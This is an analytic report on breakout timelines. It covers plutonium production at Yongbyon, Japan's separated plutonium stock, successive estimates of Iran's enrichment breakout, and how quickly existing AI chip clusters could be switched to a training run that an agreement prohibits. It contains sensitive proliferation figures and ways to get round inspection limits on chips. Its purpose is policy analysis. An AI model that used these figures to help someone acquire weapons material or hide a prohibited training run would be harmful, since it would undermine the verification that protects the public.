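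Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, combine IAEA statements with satellite images. The Yongbyon reactor probably shut down for refuelling in August 2024 and started a new cycle in mid-October. Separation began in late January 2025, about five months after the shutdown. Signs of it continued until September, about 13 months after the shutdown, though some of the later activity may have been waste treatment, which also produces steam. An earlier campaign ran from February to July 2021, a length the IAEA called consistent with processing a complete core, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. North Korea had no deadline, and the experience of the wartime American operators shows that a state in a hurry could move faster.

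Burkhard and Bridges think the 2025 campaign yielded four to six kilograms, which they consider reasonable for an aged reactor. SIPRI reports that the reactor resumed production in July 2021. If the same fuel stayed in until August 2024 and the reactor was available 80% of the time, the rule of thumb predicts about 20 kg. Either the reactor ran well below its rated output or the plant processed only part of the fuel. A year's output calculated from a reactor's rated power is best read as an upper limit. The choice of threshold also matters, since four to six kilograms is less than one significant quantity but enough for at least one weapon by the US Department of Energy's figure.

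In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that the reactor was probably still in the cycle that began in October 2024, according to 24 Chasa's *МААЕ*, a Bulgarian report that relays Reuters. After 25 months, its fuel could hold nearly 14 kg of plutonium by the rule of thumb, or only 3 to 4 kg at the rate the last cycle suggests. Inspectors can't resolve this because they have had no access to the country since 2009, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). Satellite images can show steam, warm water and lorries, but not how much plutonium the fuel contains. The state of the separation plant is also hard to determine. Euronews (2026) reported in April that Grossi had seen a rise in operations there, and in September the European Union referred to its continued operation, although the 5 MW reactor had apparently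 discharged no new fuel.

North Korea's newer light-water reactor at Yongbyon has a nominal thermal power of 100 MW. Burkhard and Bridges estimate that it could eventually make up to about 20 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, and that its fuel may already contain several kilograms. North Korea must separate the plutonium from the fuel before using it in bombs, but nobody outside the country knows whether it can do so with this fuel, which differs from the older reactor's.

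An agreement can also stop the process at more than one stage. According to the IAEA, inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor a freeze on both the 5 MW reactor and the separation plant. But a freeze leaves the plant in place. The National Research Council notes that North Korea reportedly claimed to have restarted separation in early 2003, though qualified American visitors found the plant idle in early 2004.

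### Japan: separated plutonium in stock

Japan has completed every stage except conversion for a very large amount of material. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, gives these holdings of separated plutonium at the end of 2025:

| Location | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|
| Japan | 9.9 tonnes |
| United Kingdom | 21.7 tonnes |
| France | 12.8 tonnes |
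| Total | 44.4 tonnes |

The 9.9 tonnes in Japan equal about 1,240 significant quantities. The plutonium abroad doesn't belong in a breakout estimate, because Japan could not use it unless Britain or France shipped it. But shipments can quickly add to the domestic stock, which rose by 1.3 tonnes, or 160 significant quantities, in 2025 when reactor fuel made in France arrived for the Takahama power station. Japan separated no plutonium that year.

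Most of Japan's domestic stock is either a powder that mixes plutonium and uranium oxides or finished fuel made from it. A state would need to extract the plutonium before making metal, and the IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks includes time for that. Japan has no operating commercial separation plant. Its Nuclear Regulation Authority lists the Rokkasho plant as under construction and the Tokai plant as being decommissioned. This barely affects the estimate, because it would delay Japan only if it wanted to use the further 201 tonnes of plutonium in its spent fuel.

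None of this is evidence that Japan intends to build a weapon. The Cabinet Office cites the IAEA's June 2026 conclusion that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and official policy is to reduce the stock.

### Converting a power reactor

The National Research Council reported in 2005 that about 85% of the world's power reactors were light-water reactors. A large one produces 3,000 MW of heat and discharges 220 to 270 kg of plutonium a year in its spent fuel, or around 30 significant quantities of 8 kg each. At that rate it makes one significant quantity in about two weeks, so irradiation is no longer the slow stage. But this plutonium is reactor-grade. To make weapons-grade material, the operator has to remove the fuel much earlier, before too much of the heavier plutonium isotopes builds up.

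Producing weapons plutonium requires replacing the fuel much more often. Commercial fuel typically yields 30 to 50 megawatt-days of heat per kilogram before removal, while fuel for weapons plutonium yields about one. At full power, a reactor producing 3,000 MW of heat would therefore use three tonnes of fuel a day instead of about 75 kg. A light-water reactor could not sustain that rate because it has to shut down for every refuelling. The National Research Council expects that a converted reactor would make about as much plutonium in a year as before, or somewhat more, but would generate less electricity.

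Several of these changes would be easy to notice. The reactor would stop unusually often, the grid would lose power, and the operator would need far more fresh fuel. Even where inspectors have no access, outsiders can see a shutdown. At Yongbyon's light-water reactor, satellite images last showed cooling water flowing out on 8 August 2025, and the IAEA also dated the shutdown to early August. Some power reactors, such as Canada's CANDU design, can refuel while running. Discharging their fuel early would not interrupt the electricity supply, so detection would depend much more on inspectors who count the fuel.

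Separation would also be harder, because low burn-up fuel contains only about a gram of plutonium per kilogram, so obtaining 8 kg would require processing roughly nine tonnes. Ordinary spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, by Cochran's figure, so less than one tonne would be enough, though that fuel is more radioactive. A state that could use reactor-grade plutonium would therefore avoid both the conspicuous refuelling and much of the chemical work.

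### Does reactor-grade plutonium make conversion unnecessary?

The United States grades plutonium by its share of plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up the longer fuel stays in the reactor. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Technical Realities Confronting Transition to a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* puts weapons-grade at under 7% and reactor-grade at 19% or more. Reactor-grade material gives off more heat and radiation, and the extra neutrons from plutonium-240 can make a weapon's yield lower and less predictable.

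The Natural Resources Defense Council says some supporters of civil plutonium use have been wrong to argue that these neutrons "denature" the material and make it useless for weapons, and it cites official American judgements against them. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, stated that plutonium from commercial spent fuel can be used in a weapon with a significant yield, on the order of kilotons even in extreme cases. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1994 that a relatively simple device would still yield one or a few kilotons. According to the National Research Council, the US Department of Energy said in 1997 that advanced nuclear-weapon states could make reactor-grade weapons generally comparable to their existing ones.

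The Department of Energy's claim of comparable performance concerns states such as the United States and Russia, which have long experience and don't need civil plutonium. For a state building its first weapon, the weaker claim applies, that the device would work but with a smaller and less certain yield. The sceptics' best evidence is that nuclear-armed and aspiring states have run more than 50 reactors to make military plutonium, generally at the low burn-up that produces weapons-grade material. This shows a strong preference among states that had time to choose, but not that a state in a hurry would refuse to use the plutonium it already had.

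The estimate for Japan is weeks if its government would accept reactor-grade plutonium and many months if it insisted on weapons-grade. The fissile isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 make up about 67% of Japan's domestic stock, close to the 66% in the National Research Council's typical reactor-grade mixture and far below the 94% in weapons-grade. That stock would only need conversion. To get weapons-grade plutonium, Japan would have to irradiate new fuel on an abnormal schedule, let it cool and find a plant to separate it. The IAEA counts 8 kg as a significant quantity for either grade, so its inspectors plan as if reactor-grade plutonium is usable.

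## What have the estimates for Iran shown?

Estimates of Iran's breakout time have tracked changes in its centrifuges and uranium stocks fairly well, but they have predicted Iran's actions poorly. In March 2022 the US State Department thought Iran might need only a week to make enough material for a weapon. When Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants more than three years later, Iran still had no stock of weapons-grade uranium. Almost all the estimates concern uranium rather than plutonium, because Iran never finished the Arak reactor.

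The times in the table cover producing the material but not turning it into a weapon. "The Institute" is the Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and Burkhard made their estimates.

| Iran's position in | Author | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | The Institute | 1.0–1.6 months | Stocks at 3.5% and nearly 20% |
| Mid-2014 | The Institute | 1.9–2.2 months | Interim deal in force |
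| Late 2015 | Albright and Burkhard | 2.2 months | Over 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges, 14 tons of uranium at 3.5% |
| January 2016 | Albright and Burkhard | 12.4 months | 5,060 IR-1s and a 300 kg stock; Iran reinstalls only IR-1s |
| January 2016 | Albright and Burkhard | 7–8 months | The same, but Iran also reinstalls its IR-2ms |
| February 2020 | Albright and Burkhard | 3.8 months | Stock five times the permitted size; Iran reinstalls its IR-2ms |
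| March 2022 | US State Department | As little as 1 week | Stock includes 60% uranium |
| September 2023 | The Institute | 12 days | Stock includes 60% uranium |
| May 2025 | Lincy and Milhollin | About 1 week for five weapons | Known centrifuges run continuously |

The Institute counts a different amount of uranium as one weapon's worth than Lincy and Milhollin do, but the difference is small compared with the changes in the table, where breakout time rises from about a month to a year and then falls to a week.

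### How the 2015 agreement reached a year

Iran's stock of enriched uranium in late 2015 was large enough for about eleven weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect in January 2016 and was meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough weapons-grade uranium for its first weapon. It allowed Iran to operate 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type, all at the Natanz plant. It also capped the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg and the enrichment level at 3.67%. Iran put about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m centrifuges into storage, stopped enriching uranium at its underground Fordow plant, and agreed not to make uranium metal for 15 years.

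Albright and Burkhard calculate that one weapon requires 1,250 kg of material enriched to 3.5%. The permitted stock was less than a quarter of that, so Iran would have had to make most of the material for a weapon from natural uranium.

The separative work formula shows how the two main limits combined. These times are for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, with each IR-1 doing 0.8 SWU a year:

| Centrifuges | Ample stock at 3.5% | Stock within the 300 kg cap |
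|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 1.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 5,060 | 4.0 months | 11.7 months |

A limit on either Iran's stock of enriched uranium or its enrichment plant alone would have left it three or four months from having enough material for a weapon. Both limits together extend that to nearly a year, because the smaller stock roughly triples the enrichment work needed and the smaller plant enriches at less than a third of the speed.

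The Institute's calculator, which also allows for plant losses and reinstalled centrifuges, gives 12.4 months, close to the US government's own estimate of 12.

Both of those figures assume that Iran would reinstall only its IR-1s. Albright and Burkhard write that US Energy Department officials, and later French ones, confirmed this assumption to one of them in private. If Iran reinstalled its IR-2ms too, the calculator gives seven to eight months. The advertised year therefore depended on Iran leaving these better machines in storage during a breakout.

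Albright and Burkhard expected Iran to bring the IR-2ms back early in a breakout. Iran did reinstall a set of them at its pilot plant soon after it began to breach the agreement in July 2019, but this is only indirect evidence for their view because Iran was not racing for a bomb at the time.

### How Iran lost the year again

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, first on the size of its stock and then on the enrichment level, which it raised to 4.5%. According to Lincy and Milhollin, Iran then resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, announced in January 2020 that it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges, and began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

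This was the "creep-out" that Heinonen had described. Iran's steps together removed almost all the warning time that the agreement had provided, though no single step was a rush to build a weapon.

Iran's estimated breakout time fell from seven or eight months to about four by February 2020, if both estimates assume that Iran reinstalls its IR-2m centrifuges. The headline fall from 12.4 months to 3.8 overstates the decline because only the later figure is based on that assumption. The largest proportional drop came after February 2020, when Iran began to accumulate uranium enriched to 20% and 60%.

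Iran also made its programme harder to measure. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the extra access the agreement had provided, and in June 2022 it had the agency remove its monitoring equipment. Lincy and Milhollin say this led to a loss of knowledge about essential parts of the programme, including centrifuge production.

By 17 May 2025, Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Lincy and Milhollin estimated that it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for five weapons in about a week and for eight in under two weeks. They start from five because that was Iran's target when it first worked on nuclear weapons. Enriching the uranium for five weapons would take less than four days at the output they estimate for Natanz and Fordow, so "about a week" leaves little time to prepare the plants or deal with breakdowns.

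By this point the usual breakout figure, the time needed to produce enough material for a first weapon, had become almost uninformative. Once a state has enough 60% uranium for one weapon, adding more lets it make more weapons but doesn't let it make the first one much sooner. The IAEA's estimate of Iran's 60% stock rose by about 32 kg in the four weeks before the strikes, nearly enough for another weapon on Lincy and Milhollin's assumptions. The usual breakout figure did not reflect this increase, though a count of how many weapons' worth of material Iran could produce in a month would have.

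### From material to a weapon

US intelligence agencies gave a much longer figure for the same period because they included the time needed to build a bomb. In The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from May, two of three unnamed people who knew the assessments said that, before the war of June 2025, the agencies thought Iran could probably make the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months.

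If the uranium took a week, nearly all of those months were for other work. The standard way for engineers to analyse this kind of project is a critical-path model, which lists every task, how long it takes and which other tasks have to come first. The project lasts as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, which is the critical path. Tasks outside that chain have slack, so they can run somewhat late without delaying the finish.

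In its simplest form, the model for a uranium weapon is:

time to a weapon = max(enrichment + conversion to metal, making the other components) + assembly

If enrichment takes one week and conversion takes one to three weeks, as the IAEA estimates for a well-prepared state, the uranium would be ready in two to four weeks. If the whole weapon takes three to six months, the other components determine the timeline and the uranium has at least two months of slack. Speeding up the centrifuges, or slowing them by a few weeks, would therefore not change when the weapon is ready.

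Under the 2015 agreement, by contrast, officials expected that enriching enough uranium for a weapon would take about a year and that making the rest of the weapon would take about as long, so a delay in either would have delayed the weapon. The agreement's limits on enrichment therefore increased the time Iran would need to build a weapon, as well as the time it would need to produce the material. By 2025, enriching the uranium no longer limited how soon Iran could have a weapon.

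The most detailed public model of this kind comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes a hypothetical state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, produces its own uranium ore concentrate and works in secret towards a first batch of six simple weapons. The model has about 200 tasks and 600 links between them.

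Each task has a normal and a minimum duration. The state can shorten a task by using more labour, energy and materials, within limited supplies and a budget of $190 million. It can also choose among three enrichment technologies. The model searches for the plan that finishes soonest.

| Starting position | Time to the first weapons |
|---|---|
| Uranium concentrate, normal resources | 338 weeks |
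| Uranium concentrate, double resources | 260 weeks |
| Uranium gas for enrichment and a prototype centrifuge process | 216 weeks |
| 300 kg of stolen highly enriched uranium | 208 weeks |

A state that starts with all the highly enriched uranium it needs, for example by stealing it, finishes 130 weeks sooner but still has four years of work to do. Harney and colleagues note that some people consider such a theft nearly equivalent to having a weapon. Their result contradicts that view, at least for a state that has made no other preparations.

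The model is also useful for deciding what to obstruct. One equipment purchase in the case study could be held up for 24 weeks without delaying the weapon, so an embargo that held it up for 30 weeks would delay the weapon by six weeks.

The durations are less reliable than the structure because they are the team's own engineering estimates, and secret programmes that follow an optimal plan are too rare to check them against. The 208 weeks do not conflict with the three to six months for Iran. The imagined state starts from scratch, whereas the IAEA found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons programme from 1999 to 2003 and had already worked on several components. The US figure may also refer to a single crude device instead of a batch of six.

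The main uncertainty in any estimate of Iran's time to a weapon is how much of that earlier work it could still use. Iran Watch, which updated Lincy and Milhollin's timetable after the 2025 strikes, found that earlier estimates for the weapon stage ranged from a few months to two years. This stage needs only laboratory-sized sites, so outsiders are unlikely to narrow that range by observation.

### The strikes of June 2025

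Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States also struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. US intelligence then estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon, longer than it had estimated before, according to The Straits Times.

The sources did not say which losses account for the extra six months or so. In critical-path terms, losing the centrifuges would delay a weapon only if replacing them took longer than uranium production could be put off without holding up the rest of the work. Other damage may have added more to the delay. Iran Watch reports that the attacks hit the facilities at Isfahan where Iran had made or planned to make uranium metal, and that Israel killed several senior scientists who had worked on weapons research.

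As far as anyone outside Iran knows, the attacks did not destroy the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that just before the war Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities, which is why Iran is often said to have enough for ten bombs. The agency believes about half of the stock was in tunnels at Isfahan.

Iran Watch calculated how long a hidden plant with 3,132 centrifuges would take to make enough weapons-grade uranium for five weapons. The times start when the plant is ready to run:

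| Feed | Time for five weapons |
|---|---|
| 60% uranium | 15 days |
| 5% uranium | 153 days |
| Natural uranium | 496 days |

Halving the number of centrifuges doubles each of these times. If Iran still has its uranium enriched to 60%, losing half its centrifuges would delay it by only two weeks. If it lost that uranium but kept all its centrifuges, the delay would be more than four months, even with plenty of uranium enriched to 5%.

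The estimates therefore depend mostly on the stock. It holds almost all the enrichment work that Iran did before the strikes, and a much smaller plant could finish enriching it. The stock is also already a gas, while natural uranium would have to be converted first, and the strikes heavily damaged Iran's declared conversion plant. Recovering half of the stock would be enough for five weapons.

Iran Watch concluded that it was impossible to predict how long Iran would need, and published scenarios instead of an estimate. If Iran could recover most of its material and some of its centrifuges, it might make enough weapons material for a small arsenal in less than a month once a plant was running. If it could recover little or nothing, it might need several years. This range comes from uncertainty about what Iran has left, so a better calculation would not narrow it.

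### The war of 2026

The second campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and most of the military leadership (Bulin, 2026). In May, after two months of war, US agencies still estimated that Iran would need between nine months and a year to build a weapon.

The Straits Times gives two reasons. American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and the arms industry, although Israel struck some nuclear sites. Few major nuclear targets also remained that either country could destroy easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, said that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in underground sites that American bombs could not reach. The newspaper suggests that setting the programme back much further might require destroying or removing this material,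 and US officials had considered sending ground forces to retrieve it.

The nine months to a year start when Iran decides to build a weapon, not when the estimate is made. If the estimate was the same in May 2026 as in the summer of 2025, either Iran had done little to shorten the time or it had shortened it without the agencies noticing.

Some officials and experts think the attacks achieved more than the estimate implies. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has argued that Iran would be less able to defend its nuclear sites if it rushed for a weapon. That could make a breakout easier to interrupt without changing how long an uninterrupted one would take. David Albright, who runs the Institute, said the killing of scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. His objection applies directly to the estimate, but nobody has quantified the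 effect.

Information about the stock has not improved since May. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. According to that text, the agency withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for safety reasons. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation a few days later. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared the arrangement void that November.

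The agency's November 2026 report says that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). This reflects missing evidence, not a finding of diversion. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium enriched to 60% had not moved. The agency also cannot verify the location of about 8,600 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

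Inspectors know even less about a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Calculating Iran's breakout time now requires guessing both the size of its uranium stock and its number of centrifuges.

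### What do breakout figures predict?

Iran's behaviour before June 2025 is the best available test of whether a short breakout estimate predicts a breakout. About 39 months passed between the State Department's one-week estimate and the first strikes, and anyone who had read the estimate as a forecast would have been wrong throughout. IAEA inspectors found particles enriched to as much as 84% at Fordow in January 2023, but they later verified that Iran had not accumulated any uranium enriched above 60%.

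Lincy and Milhollin explain why a state might not use inspected sites to make a weapon. It would risk detection before it succeeded, break its treaty commitments, become a pariah and invite an attack on those sites. Faster enrichment does not make these consequences less severe, but it gives others less time to impose them.

The record shows that Iran did not use its short breakout time to make weapons-grade uranium, but not whether it had given up on weapons or what it would have done if the threat of attack had been weaker. The IAEA and US intelligence agencies say that Iran halted its effort to develop a warhead in 2003, while Israel and some experts believe it secretly kept important parts going. In mid-2024 the US agencies stopped stating that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

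Since the strikes, Iran's capacity to build a nuclear weapon has fallen, but its motive to build one appears to have grown. The US estimate of how long Iran would need has roughly doubled. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* (2026) reports that Western officials see a greater risk of Iran secretly pursuing a weapon than before the first attacks. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the war may be strengthening the argument within Iran for building one.

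Iranian officials have given some sign of this. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites an October 2025 television interview with Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader. He said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. One official's regret is weak evidence of a policy, and the Western assessment is anonymous. But if that assessment is right, the risk has risen even though breakout time has lengthened, and anyone who used breakout time to measure danger would have wrongly concluded that the danger had fallen.

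The public usually hears a worst-case number without its range or end point, so people mistake a week to enriched uranium for a week to a bomb. In September 2026, President Trump said that Iran had been "very close to obtaining" a nuclear weapon. US intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran would need three to six months after deciding to build one. The main argument against using worst-case figures to guide policy is that a government that treats the shortest possible time as the likely one may attack when it could have waited. The attack may then give the other state a better reason to want the weapon.

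Albright and Burkhard defend worst-case estimates as a measure of the risk that Iran's capacity creates, regardless of what its leaders intend. Their estimates stop at the production of the material partly because work on the weapon itself would probably take place at secret sites, and other countries might not detect it until Iran tested a device. They conclude that the best way to prevent a weapon is to stop Iran from accumulating the material, which requires knowing how fast it could do so.

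Their argument is sound as long as inspectors can measure the stock and count the centrifuges. Governments can then use a short breakout time to work out how often to inspect and how quickly they would have to respond, whatever Iran intends. They can't decide whether to attack from breakout time alone, because that also depends on how likely Iran is to break out, which Albright and Burkhard deliberately do not estimate. The critics are therefore mostly objecting to how politicians use the figures, although analysts could make misuse harder by always publishing the end point and the range.

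Since June 2025 the defence has been weaker, because inspectors can no longer measure the capacity either. In the worst case that fits the known facts, breakout would now take less than a month once a hidden plant was ready, and that estimate will stay under a month until someone finds the 60% uranium. Governments have had to rely more on evidence of what Iran is doing. Israel National News' *Israeli Assessment* reported in November 2026 that Israel's defence establishment thought the threat was still taking shape and that Israel could probably still act in several months' time. That judgement about the response window depends on Israeli intelligence noticing if Iran speeds up.

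## How long does it take to turn existing AI chips to a prohibited training run?

Breakout could take from a few days to several years, depending mainly on the size of the run and the number of chips. An actor with one of the largest data centres could exceed the strictest proposed training limit within hours of starting a run, so it would spend most of its breakout time preparing. Reaching the same limit with 16 chips would take years.

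An estimate has five stages:

1. taking the chips off their existing work;
2. reconfiguring the network, storage and software for training;
3. preparing the data and the training code;
4. the training run itself;
5. post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful one.

Engineers can prepare data and code while the chips are still doing other work, so some of these stages overlap:

breakout time = max(freeing the chips + reconfiguration, preparing data and code) + training run + post-training

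As with plutonium, a stage that the actor has already completed counts as zero.

### The training run

The length of the run is a single division:

run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40% utilization, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which gives these times:

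| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 14,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 30 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 3 days | 5 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 2 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 9.5 months | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2,500 years | 40 years | 2.8 years | 145 days |

One AI company used a cluster of about 14,000 H100-equivalents for a training run described in 2026. Scher and colleagues put the largest data centres in 2025 at more than 100,000. A site with a million could complete the largest run in the table in about two weeks, if its chips worked together as efficiently as those in smaller clusters.

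The estimated time depends a good deal on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, instead of five. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit, and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic.

Nobody would start a 40-year run, because a later run on better chips would overtake it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates how long a run can usefully last. If better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets together multiply what a developer can achieve in a day of training by G each year, a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date should train for 1/ln(G) years. Current yearly growth is 1.37-fold for chip performance per dollar, threefold for algorithms and 3.5-fold for spending, so G is about 14.4 and the longest useful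 run lasts about four and a half months.

An agreement that slowed progress would make longer runs worthwhile. If chips kept improving at the same rate but algorithms stopped improving and budgets stopped growing, the same formula would put the longest worthwhile run at a little over three years. A two-year run on a small hidden cluster, which makes little sense today, could therefore become worthwhile under an agreement meant to prevent it.

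### A check against a real run

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail about one run to test the formula. The company trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beam has 501 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. A standard approximation counts six operations per active parameter per token:

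6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The run used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. Under the table's assumptions, the run should have taken a week, but it took 21.9 days.

Low utilization explains most of the gap. The chips ran at 21% of their peak speed when the run was going smoothly, but averaged 18% because they were slow to return to that speed after each restart. At 18%, the formula gives 15.5 days. Interruptions took up most of the remaining time. The run recovered from failures 103 times, and the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days.

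The threefold difference is larger than Albright and Burkhard's correction for Iran's centrifuges, which lengthened the breakout time in their example by about half. But one run isn't enough to determine what utilization to assume. Reflection AI's utilization fell below 8% when it trained Beam on very long documents. The company also improved quickly. After its engineers installed a set of fixes for the last fifth of the run, the share of time that produced lasting progress rose from 73% to 92%. It is reasonable to keep the table's 40% for a worst-case estimate, but the forecast time for a team that has just converted a cluster should probably be two or three times longer.

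### Getting the chips ready

We found no measurements of how long it takes to convert a whole cluster from inference to training, although companies that move chips between the two may well have them. The published measurements cover only parts of the conversion.

The software changes can be very quick. *DynaTrain* (2026) reports a system that takes under two seconds to change how a training job divides a 70-billion-parameter model among 128 chips. According to *Spotlight* (2026), restarting an inference program in a new layout takes about two minutes, mostly to start its scheduler and load the model. At a larger scale, Reflection AI's 6,144 chips typically resumed training 9.7 minutes after a failure. They needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed, or about an hour in total.

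All of these systems had already been set up for their task. A cluster that has only run inference would probably take longer to start, because training tolerates faults less well. If one machine fails during inference, the others can keep answering requests. In training, all the machines have to exchange results at every step, so one slow machine stalls the whole job, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains in describing a 504-chip cluster. Engineers would have to find and replace slow or faulty machines before a large run could make steady progress.

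Freeing the chips is partly a matter of scheduling. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training a model on Alps, a shared Swiss supercomputer. When another project needed the entire machine for about two weeks, the Apertus team kept training at night and on weekends, adjusting its schedule at short notice. Operators can therefore switch a very large machine between jobs within a day if it already has the right network and software.

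A commercial data centre also has customers. In Gan's model, a leading AI company working at full speed uses half its computing capacity to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and the remaining 45% to serve customers. Taking over that 45% would interrupt a paid service, and outsiders would soon notice. The model includes a delay before a country can restart its programme, but the length of that delay is an assumption.

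Preparing data and code could be the longest stage for a beginner. Reflection AI had to collect, filter and deduplicate trillions of tokens before training Beam. An experienced developer would already have most of the data and code it needed. If an agreement permitted medium-sized runs, the developer could also keep its staff in practice and its code working. This stage might therefore add nothing to the breakout time of the actors that other parties worry about most.

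### After the main run

After Beam's main training run, Reflection AI trained the model for another four days on specialised material and longer documents. It then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips and took more than twice as many chip-days as the main run. The main run and these two phases together lasted about eight weeks.

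Whether a breakout estimate should include post-training depends on the end point. At its average pace, Beam passed 10^24 FLOP after about a week. Under an agreement with that limit, the breakout would have been complete then, although the company still needed about seven weeks to finish the model. If the agreement instead prohibited models with a particular capability, the full eight weeks would be the better estimate.

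### Can inference capacity train models?

The most common AI chips can run both inference and training. Reflection AI used the same racks of GB300s, with the same links between them, for training and for most of its inference. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, developers could likely repurpose even some chips designed for inference to do training without much effort.

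Memory is a more serious limit. Running a finished model mainly requires storing its parameters, often in a compact format. Training also requires storing a more precise copy of them and records of how each one has been changing. For a model of Beam's size, an 8-bit copy for inference takes about half a terabyte, while the 32-bit master copy that Reflection AI kept during training takes two. *CTRL* (2026) describes a case with smaller chips, where each chip had 24 gigabytes of memory but would have needed 30.5, even with the training data for a model divided among four chips. An actor with such chips would have to spread the model over more of them or train a smaller model.

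Fast links between machines are just as important for a large training run. Each machine in the 504-chip cluster has eight chips and eight network ports with a combined capacity of 3,200 gigabits a second. Ordinary text inference needs far less communication between machines, so a data centre built cheaply for inference might lack the network for a large training run. Its owner would then have to install one.

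*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference. Inspectors could allow fast links within a set of, for example, 128 chips, but limit the set's outside connection so that it could carry text but not the data that machines exchange during training. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. A set of 128 H100s alone would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP. To go faster, the owner would have to remove the restrictions and connect the sets, and on-site inspectors would have a good chance of seeing this.

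Chips could also be built so that they cannot train models at all. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, mentions chips with a model's parameters built in, which can run only that model. Such chips would add nothing to a country's breakout capacity, but its existing chips would be as easy to convert as before.

Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction between training and inference because most of the work is running the model to generate attempts, called rollouts. *SortedRL* (2026) finds that rollouts can take 70% of the computing resources. For Beam, 4 to 5.5 chips generated rollouts for every chip that updated the model. An actor could therefore leave most of its chips on inference and convert only about a fifth.

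Converting the chips would still take some work. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rollouts use the same programs as commercial inference but must meet stricter conditions. The slowest attempts hold up each round of training, and the inference chips' calculations must closely match the training chips'. Beam also needed more than 20 clusters of other computers to run the environments where it practised its tasks.

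Limits on links between machines would probably hinder reinforcement learning less than the main training run. Chips in the main run exchange data almost constantly, while the inference chips in reinforcement learning need a new copy of the model only after an update. *SortedRL* reports that a round of rollouts for a strong 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

An agreement also has to specify whether rollouts count towards a FLOP limit. If rollouts take 70% of the computation and the agreement doesn't count them, an actor could do more than three times as much reinforcement learning as the limit appears to allow.

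### Limits on runs and limits on clusters

A cluster of 16 chips would take five years to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP, while a cluster of 100,000 would take seven hours. A limit on run size therefore does not by itself ensure time to respond, so negotiators who want a minimum breakout time also have to limit how fast a cluster can work.

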